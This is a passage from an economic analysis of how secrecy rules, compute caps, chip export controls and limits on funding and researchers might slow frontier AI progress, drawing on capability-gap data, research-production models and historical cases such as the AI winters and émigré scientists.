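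The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

AISI also ran models in simulated networks, where they must plan and carry out a whole attack. In one simulation, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind, so the gap has narrowed on AISI's tests. But Epoch's figure for the gap rose slightly,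 from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026.

Both results predate the followers' response to a large jump in the leading models' abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest gains in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and the institute says its results can't predict whether open-weight models will match them soon. In May Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A joint British and American government test then found Kimi K3 far behind those models at attacking software, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier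 US models by a wide margin* reports, so a follower can be close to the leaders in one ability and well behind in another.

The leading AI company changes every few months. In Epoch's scores, OpenAI led with GPT-5 in August 2025, Google overtook it in November, and OpenAI regained first place in December. Google led again in February 2026, then OpenAI in March. Most of the margins were under two points, much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and the company with the newest model has a natural advantage. Still, neither company stayed ahead for long by keeping secrets.

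### What a lag between models can't reveal

A developer may understand an idea but lack the chips to use it. Epoch AI suggests that a new training run typically takes three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. If a follower trails the leader by four months and needs three for training, it has about a month after the leader's release to work out what to do. The follower has probably learned the idea earlier, found it independently, or reached the same ability in some other way. In each case, the lag in capability is longer than the time the follower needed to learn from the release.

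The measured gap can also be shorter than the time an idea stays secret. A company that catches up through distillation or better data may never learn the withheld method. The leading company may also have used the method internally for months before selling a product based on it. The four to seven months that Epoch and AISI measured are therefore only a rough guide to how long ideas stay secret.

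### Faster progress with less sharing

AI progress seems to have accelerated since the frontier labs stopped publishing their best methods, which is the opposite of what we would expect if secrecy slowed it. In Epoch's table, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142 in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. The first 16-point gain took about 23 months and the second took about 14.

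This doesn't refute the argument for a ban, because much else changed at the same time. Companies spent far more on chips, and the leading labs hired rapidly. According to Zeki's data, research and engineering staff has grown since 2022 by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic. In a hypothetical case, if the labs' resources tripled the rate of progress and secrecy cut that rate by a third, progress would still be twice as fast as before, but slower than it would have been without secrecy. Companies also tend to guard their methods more closely when those methods become more valuable, so rapid progress may cause secrecy.

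Secrecy also has less effect as a lab's staff grows, because colleagues within a company can still share findings. When a lab doubles its research staff, twice as many people can build on each internal finding. Outside the labs, researchers were publishing more papers than ever and releasing more of their code and data, and anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic could read those papers.

A law that only required AI companies to keep their research secret would probably add little delay at the frontier. Companies already try to protect their secrets and can sue employees who take documents to a rival, yet most competitors have stayed only months behind. Criminal penalties might have more effect if they also stopped researchers from changing employers or describing their work to new colleagues.

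To separate the effect of secrecy from that of money and chips, economists would need labs with similar resources but different access to their rivals' ideas, like the American biochemists and biologists during the boycott of German science. But the frontier labs hire from each other and can use each other's products, and the companies with less access to their ideas usually have fewer chips too. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so either company would probably have fallen behind even if it had known all of Anthropic's methods.

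## How much would limiting computing power slow research?

A limit on compute slows each group's own work, so unlike a ban on sharing, it can delay even the last breakthrough. In the chain model, halving every group's discovery rate doubles the time to finish, however long the chain is.

Labs use compute to train the systems they release and to run experiments, which are mostly smaller training runs that test which ideas work. Experiments use far more of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent only 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs.

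*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast "effective compute" grows, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms let the same compute accomplish three times as much. Together, these multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year. If a government froze the amount of compute and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still triple every year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 45 percent of the former pace, or 2.2 times slower. But improving algorithms requires experiments, which also need compute, so a freeze might slow that improvement too.

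### How much compute does a new idea need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and worked out how much compute the original research on each one had used. Half of them would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed could perform in about 11 hours. Nine of the methods needed almost no computation, because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still need many chips to test, such as ZeRO, which spreads training across machines and took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

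Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the secret methods of frontier labs, so the true requirements may be higher, but researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully. Among methods that needed significant computation, the total required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, half of new methods in 2028 will need more than about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

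An idea can be cheap to find and expensive to use. Barnett counts each method once, but scale-dependent improvements account for most of the measured gain, and a lab with few chips gets little from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they reach the limit set by training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

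A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, capability rises until A reaches 100 and then stays at 10,000, even if the algorithms keep improving. The real effect of limited compute is less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pre-training algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. At these rates, a lab limited to small-scale training would advance at a little under half the frontier's pace, measured logarithmically.

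Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested this on small language models of two sizes. Methods they had classified as independent of compute gave gains of up to 3.5-fold at both sizes. Those classified as compute-dependent made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. A cap on compute would thus reduce progress from compute-dependent methods but largely spare progress from the rest. If Steven Byrnes is right about a new paradigm that needs very little compute, a cap would not delay its discovery or use.

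### When the supply of compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect a much larger effect. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

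In their model, experimental compute is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. Algorithms improve by

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is experimental compute, λ sets how much extra compute helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast, and the time horizon lengthens half as fast too. If E stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

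Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The dates are doubtful because they extend a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, and it has recently doubled about every three. Progress could still be proportional to compute, but that relationship depends on the assumption that extra researchers make no difference. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicted that a compute slowdown would have a milder effect, partly because companies would put more effort into algorithms.

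### Can researchers replace missing chips?

A lab with fewer chips could hire more people to design its experiments carefully and choose only the most promising ones. Economists measure how well this works with the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose chips become 10 percent cheaper relative to researchers. If labs respond by using about 20 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If they use the same amount per researcher, it is 0.

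The table shows an invented lab in which compute and researchers start out equally important. It then loses three quarters of its compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort after the cut | Researchers needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 percent | 2.25 times as many |
| 1 | 50 percent | 4 times as many |
| 0.5 | 40 percent | No number is enough; the most the lab can reach is 50 percent |
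| 0 | 25 percent | Extra researchers add nothing |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough people can make up for any shortage of chips. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of chips limits research speed however many researchers there are. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes, rather than measures, a value that matches the second row of the table, where a lab needs four times the compute to double its research speed.

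Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected staff numbers, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their basic estimate is 2.58, which implies that researchers can easily replace compute.

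The other version assumes that experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. The estimate then drops to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value in the last row of the table.

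The two versions give different results because they use different prices for compute. Over the decade, labs devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. The basic version uses the price of a FLOP, which became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, so the labs seem to have switched to the cheaper input. The other version uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose relative to wages because frontier models grew so fast. In that version, the labs paid more for experiments because they couldn't do without them.

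The data can't show which version is right. Labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies a far higher ratio. The elasticity estimates would not change if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the years. The assumption is the biggest problem for the version with near-frontier experiments, because it makes the number of these experiments the same for every lab in every year. The basic result also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, which makes compute and researchers weak complements.

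A lab could settle the question by giving its teams random amounts of compute and staff and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Chip controls on China

In October 2022 the US government began to require a licence for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and restricted sales of equipment for making such chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for the Chinese market that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The government restricted the H800 too in October 2023. It has changed the rules several times since. In 2025, for example, it blocked a weaker chip, the H20, and allowed it again a few months later.

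Chinese developers have mostly stayed within months of the American leaders. The controls may have caused some of that gap, but American companies also had more money and a head start in language models. The gap is smaller than it would have been under a fully effective chip ban, because Chinese companies stockpiled chips before the rules took effect, rented them abroad, bought smuggled ones and distilled American models.

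The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. According to Sanderson and colleagues, its training took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.8 million hours on H100s and performed no better.

Some people conclude that the shortage of chips pushed DeepSeek to invent more efficient methods. Its engineers compressed the data that attention has to store, did much of the arithmetic at low precision and wrote software that made up for the H800's slow connections. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do any of this. If the controls prompted this work, they also helped the whole industry learn to do more with fewer chips, because DeepSeek published its methods.

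DeepSeek's chief executive, however, said that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips. This suggests that DeepSeek could not easily replace chips with ingenuity. The training figure also covers only V3's final run, not the experiments before it. And since the H800 was still a powerful chip, V3 doesn't show what DeepSeek would have managed under the stricter rules of 2023.

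Most of V3's saving came from its "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, whereas Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion. That difference alone cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of 11, about the same as the gap in training time. Google researchers had published a mixture of experts for language models in 2017, five years before the first controls, so the design wasn't a response to the shortage, although the shortage may have encouraged DeepSeek to adopt it. It is unclear whether the shortage slowed DeepSeek's research overall, because we can't observe what the company would have done with more chips.

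Of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for V3, DeepSeek had developed five and taken the other twelve from elsewhere. In the example with an elasticity of 1, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute and an equal staff works at 32 percent of the rival's pace, but it can keep up much better if it can read the rival's findings. Export controls would therefore probably have slowed DeepSeek more if other researchers had stopped publishing.

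### When chips do the research

In *automated AI research*, AI systems do most of the work, so compute has a third use, running the researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers a lab could run. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that AI as good as a top expert would need no more compute to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use none of its compute to serve customers.

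A limit on compute slows research more when the research is automated. The hypothetical lab in the table lost three quarters of its chips but kept its staff. If AI systems did all its research, the same cut would also remove three quarters of its researchers, and research effort would fall to 25 percent of its previous level whatever the elasticity. The lab could reduce this loss by shifting chips from serving customers to research.

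AI companies have begun to report how much research their systems do. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these figures:

| Measure | Reported change | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes under high-level supervision | From about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
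| Productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff | Fourfold | People judge their own speed poorly |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running AI for internal coding | 100-fold rise in six months | OpenAI didn't give the starting share, and spending isn't output |

These companies benefit from looking advanced, and outsiders can't check most of the numbers. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found smaller self-reported gains, between 1.4-fold and twofold. The systems also have clear gaps. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced humans can complete. Still, every measure in the table rose or started high, and AI is very likely giving the labs some help.

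### Would fixed compute stop an automated lab?

AI researchers might improve the algorithms they run on, so that the same chips support more and better researchers, who improve the algorithms further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether this could continue with a fixed amount of compute. Fixed compute is an obstacle because it limits the number of experiments, but Forethought argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

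That reply fails in Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed for any training run. A lab can then run twice as many experiments of the old size, but it can also train a frontier model that is effectively twice as large. If experiments must match the new frontier, the lab can run no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues, one of whom also works at Forethought, call the evidence mixed. Small experiments sometimes mislead, but researchers already use them to predict the results of larger ones and may get better at it.

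AI researchers can also think longer about each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a set of research tasks with different amounts of compute for reasoning. The more it reasoned, the more it got out of its experiments. A set-up that pushed its reasoning beyond the usual maximum cost 53 percent more in total and was 1.38 times as compute-efficient. The 95 percent interval for that efficiency figure is 0.86 to 2.18, so the reasoning beyond the usual maximum may have brought no gain.

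If compute is not a bottleneck, progress could accelerate sharply. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take about three quarters as long as the one before, and AI would be improving ten times as fast within a year and a half. The calculation relies on past research, done while compute was growing quickly. Some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more compute, so the calculation may overstate the speedup for a lab whose compute is fixed.

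Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would speed up even if compute and human staff stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. They estimate this at 1, because both roughly tripled each year.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the unknown.
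3. How many points AI gains as algorithms improve. They estimate this at 6.5, using natural logarithms, so tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the second quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. If Anthropic's staff are right that their productivity has risen fourfold, it rose by about 9 percent per point. With a twofold gain, the increase would be only 4 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is growing stronger.

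For now, freezing both compute and staff would probably make progress slow down over time, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, rather than threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent with all else equal, and 9 percent would exceed it. Research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would push the threshold back up. Algorithms that need more compute would also help less once compute stopped growing, which makes a slowdown more likely.

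Tasks that AI can't do may also hold the loop back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks in which doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the number of tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out limits on training and experimental compute, so it can't show whether a cap on chips would stop the loop.

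### Do automated labs need outside findings?

A lab with millions of AI researchers would probably depend less on other labs' discoveries. Its researchers could still share every result with each other immediately under a ban on communication between companies. Suppose one of ten equal labs automates its research and becomes ten times as fast as each of the others. It would then make 53 percent of the field's discoveries. Since the slowdown factor can't exceed 1/s, where s is the lab's share of discoveries, ending communication between labs could make the chain of discoveries take at most 1.9 times as long, compared with a limit of 10 when the labs were equal.

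If all ten labs sped up equally, the slowdown factor would stay the same, though silence would cost fewer years.

An automated lab could still benefit from its rivals' work for two reasons. Copies of one AI system may think alike, so a million of them may explore the same few ideas and miss one that a different system would find. The lab may also have far more ideas than it has compute to test. If so, a rival's published result saves the lab the compute it would have used to get that result itself, and a ban on sharing would slow the lab most if compute were also limited.

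## How much would limiting money and people slow research?

A lab that loses half its researchers usually works at more than half its former pace. Managers can drop the least promising projects first, and those who stay no longer duplicate the work of those who left. They also spend less time keeping each other informed. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk, while a team of five has only 10. Software engineers call this effect Brooks's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends to teams of humans and AI systems.

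Economists usually describe the relationship with a formula named after the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × S^p

A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms, and S is the number of researchers. β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and θ is a constant. Whitfill and colleagues used the same formula with experimental compute in place of researchers. The exponent p sets how much the number of researchers matters:

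| p | Pace after losing half the researchers | Pace after losing nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.75 | 59 percent | 18 percent |
| 0.5 | 71 percent | 32 percent |
| 0.2 | 87 percent | 63 percent |

Nobody knows the right value of p for AI. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier estimates from many fields and found an average of about 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher when studies measured research by labour, which is the relevant measure here. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75.

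The data are often too poor to show how much limiting money and people would slow research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that researchers frequently can't rule out p = 0, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. This probably reflects poor measurement more than a real lack of effect. In computer chess, for example, one could count only the people who work on the best programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and the first number may grow much faster than the second. A count of people also misses the growth in compute for experiments.

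A one-time cut in the number of researchers would cause only a limited delay if hiring then resumed. According to figures from Zeki Data, OpenAI's research and engineering staff has roughly doubled each year. If a government removed half the researchers in a field growing that fast, and growth then continued at the old rate, the field's headcount would stay one year behind where it would otherwise have been. In Jones's formula, progress would eventually be one year behind too, whatever the value of p. A lasting limit on headcount would delay progress far more.

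### Work that extra people can't shorten

Jones's formula implies that with enough researchers, progress could be as fast as anyone liked. In a report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. However many engineers joined a robot factory today, they couldn't double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times.

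AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run proportionally shorter. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine them. Trammell calls the tools for doing this "parallelization technology". In his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools that let them all work at once.

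Work that can't be divided reduces the benefit of adding people more than it reduces the harm of losing them. Suppose a project takes ten months, with four spent waiting for training runs and six on work that the staff can share. Doubling the staff would shorten the project by three months, to seven. Halving the staff would lengthen it by six months, to 16, so work would proceed at 63 percent of its former pace.

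If a lab employs 4,000 researchers but can coordinate only 3,000 at once, it could lose 1,000 without slowing down. Trammell thinks research has usually been limited more by a lack of researchers and other resources than by coordination. If that is still true of AI labs, most cuts would slow them. His warning about coordination is mainly about AI systems that do research, because their number could grow much faster than anyone's ability to coordinate them.

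In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the forecasters Greenblatt and Lifland assume that p is about 0.7 when a lab grows from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Under those assumptions, a lab that shrank from 200,000 to 4,000 would keep about 31 percent of its pace, and one that shrank from 4,000 to 800 would keep about 32 percent. Losing the last 3,200 researchers would therefore slow the lab by about the same proportion as losing the 196,000 before them. Greenblatt and Lifland also think that the best researchers matter more than typical ones, so a limit that drove away a few of the best could slow research more than losing the same number of typical researchers.

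Separate teams can be worth paying for even when they seem to duplicate each other's work. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised the US Air Force to run several parallel projects when it wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best and could build prototypes cheaply. The search for a new AI paradigm through small experiments fits that description, so closing small teams might slow that search more than closing the same number of language model teams would slow the refinement of language models.

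### What the AI winters removed

AI has lost much of its funding before, in periods known as AI winters. The first came in stages. In 1966 a committee set up by the US government published a very sceptical report on machine translation, and the government then cut funding for it dramatically. According to Technology's Stories, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), began to cut its AI funding in the early 1970s because the field's pioneers had not built the thinking machines they had promised. DARPA and other parts of the Department of Defense provided most of the federal money for AI, according to the US National Academies.

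Britain's cuts followed a report by James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, wanted help deciding which AI projects to support. John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. The report was also not wholly independent, as *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer.

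According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill thought that studies of factory automation had brought tangible gains and that computers had helped psychology and neurology. He was much more dismissive of research into AI for its own sake, including general-purpose robots. After his report came out in 1973, the British government ended its support for AI in most universities.

Some work continued. Researchers at Edinburgh helped develop Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", but he was defending his record, and that year two other advisers recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. In the United States, a doctoral student at Stanford built MYCIN, which used about 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections. According to Defense Media Network,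 it was right in 69 percent of test cases.

Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* goes further, arguing that the AI community grew steadily throughout the 1970s. The US military hadn't lost interest either. War on the Rocks reports that in 1981 a panel of the military's civilian advisers ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defence in the 1990s. DARPA's next big programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, spent $1 billion on AI and advanced computers between 1983 and 1993.

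It is very hard to tell how much the cuts delayed AI, because the computers of the time were so weak that no grant could have made up for it. War on the Rocks calls computing power the key limit on progress. The experiments in the transformer paper would have taken about 1.3 million years at a million operations a second, roughly the speed of an AI lab's computer in the 1970s.

Faster computers alone wouldn't have made the methods of the 1970s work either. Programs that proved theorems searched through sequences of logical steps, and the number of sequences multiplied with every step. If there are ten options at each step, a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Lighthill used this "combinatorial explosion" to explain why better computers had done so little for theorem proving. Researchers also needed new methods, and more money might have helped them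 find those sooner.

A second winter began in the late 1980s, when expert systems like MYCIN failed to become the business investors had hoped for. Important work on neural networks appeared anyway. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs, which a telephone company funded, published a network that learned to read handwritten digits. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter in Munich and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland, outside the countries that had cut back the most, published the LSTM. Karpathy's comparison of AlexNet in 2012 with the networks of 1989 suggests that progress between them depended mostly on faster chips and larger collections of pictures. The winters may have delayed both a little, but the chips mostly came from an industry that didn't depend on AI grants.

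The British cuts also moved some research abroad. Geoffrey Hinton studied for his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, had trouble finding money for his work in Britain and went to California. In 1986, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, he published the paper that popularised backpropagation, the method computers still use to work out how to adjust a neural network's parameters.

### When companies pay for research

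The main British funder could once start an AI winter by withdrawing its support. Today private companies pay for frontier AI with money from investors and customers. Investors may lose faith, as they did with expert systems, but no single committee can cut off every lab. A lab that earns enough from its products could also keep going without new investment.

A freeze on spending would therefore have to come from a law or a market crash. If spending on chips stopped growing, but chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 62 percent as fast, a slowdown factor of 1.6.

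The real slowdown would probably be larger, because labs would also have less compute for experiments. But it would take time to appear, because an AI company can keep using chips it has already bought, whereas a university group stops work soon after its grant runs out.

### Mathematicians who arrived and scientists who died

The effect of limiting the number of researchers is harder to judge, because researchers affect each other's work. They share ideas, but they also compete for jobs and attention. Economists have studied both effects in cases where the number of researchers suddenly rose or fell.

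When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians (nearly a tenth) moved abroad, about a third of them to the United States. They brought decades of work that Western mathematicians had hardly seen. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (George Borjas and Kirk Doran, 2012) compared American mathematicians in fields where the Soviets were strong with those in other fields.

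American mathematicians who worked in the same fields as the Soviet newcomers became less productive. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper that became a major success. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole grew much. University posts and journal pages were limited, so the newcomers partly displaced other mathematicians.

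In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied an earlier migration, that of chemists who fled Nazi Germany. They found that US patenting in the émigrés' fields rose by 31 percent after 1933, mainly because the émigrés attracted new researchers to those fields. In a growing field, newcomers can add to the work of others without displacing them. AI labs have been hiring quickly, so they probably resemble American chemistry in the 1930s more than American mathematics in the 1990s. If investment fell sharply, though, the number of jobs might limit AI research more than the number of qualified people, and restrictions on people would then do little more to slow it.

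In *Superstar Extinction*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover. Output fell most for those whose research topics were closest to the dead scientist's, which suggests that losing the scientist's ideas hurt their work more than losing the scientist's contacts.

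Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen examined a larger set of deaths, those of 452 leading scientists, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After a death, former collaborators published much less in the scientist's field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 percent more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader of the field.

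A law that removed the leaders of AI research might therefore slow their close colleagues and give others a chance to try something new. The comparison with the life sciences holds only if outsiders can still enter the field, because newcomers filled the gap that leaders left there.

### Visas, contracts and passports

Governments and companies already restrict the movement of AI researchers, usually to keep an advantage over rivals. American companies hire many foreign researchers on H-1B visas, and most employers share a cap of 85,000 new visas a year. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on many new applications. A frontier lab can afford that for a researcher it badly wants, but a small company may not be able to.

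A researcher who can't enter one country can often do similar work in another. Among the leading authors at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a major AI conference, the think tank MacroPolo found that 47 percent had taken their first degree in China but only 28 percent worked there, while 42 percent worked in the United States. If fewer of those educated in China could move to America, many would presumably do their research there instead. Companies can also move jobs. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Britta Glennon found that multinational firms short of H-1B visas hired more people abroad, particularly in China, India and Canada.

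China has its own travel restrictions. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Researchers under such rules continue to work in China, so the rules affect total research mainly by limiting what they learn from people abroad.

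Moving researchers between countries may change total progress little. Suppose that one country has 8,000 researchers and another has 2,000, that the two countries work on different problems, and that p is 0.5 in each. If 1,000 researchers move from the first country to the second, research slows by 6 percent in the first and speeds up by 22 percent in the second. Together, the countries make 3 percent more progress than before. If the same 1,000 people left the field instead, total progress would fall by 4 percent. The gain from moving would disappear if the second country lacked chips for the newcomers, or if its researchers repeated what the first country had done.

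Non-compete clauses stop employees from joining a rival for a set period. California, where most of the American frontier labs are based, doesn't enforce them. In Britain they can be valid, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some departing staff away from competitors for up to a year, on full pay. If 5 percent of a field's researchers changed jobs each year and all of them sat idle for a year, the field would lose about 5 percent of its workforce at any time. At p = 0.5, that loss would slow research by only 2.5 percent, not counting any effect on leaks.

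Noncompete clauses also drive people to other states. Michigan accidentally began to enforce them in 1985, when it changed its competition law. *Regional disadvantage?* (Matt Marx, Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming, 2015) found that inventors then became more likely to leave for states that didn't enforce them, especially inventors whose patents were more influential. Keeping researchers in their jobs might even speed up the labs that employ them. Trammell notes that, in some economic models, technology would develop much faster if researchers never left to start competing firms.

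### Banning new labs, investment and training

The LessWrong commenter who proposed penalties for sharing would ideally also dissolve the labs and ban founding new ones, funding AI research, and paying or training researchers.

A ban on new labs would probably slow research the least by itself. A ban in 2020 would have prevented the founding of Anthropic and DeepSeek, but many of their researchers would have worked for other companies. The field would have lost some variety, and older labs would have faced less competition.

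A ban on training new researchers would work slowly, because today's researchers could continue for decades. It would mainly stop the workforce from growing. If the number of researchers had doubled every year before the ban and then stayed constant, Jones's formula would give 4.3 years' worth of progress over the next ten years with p = 0.5, and three years' worth with p = 1. This assumes that progress was steady before the ban and depends only on researchers. The delay would be shorter if programmers and physicists taught themselves AI research, or if AI systems did more of the work.

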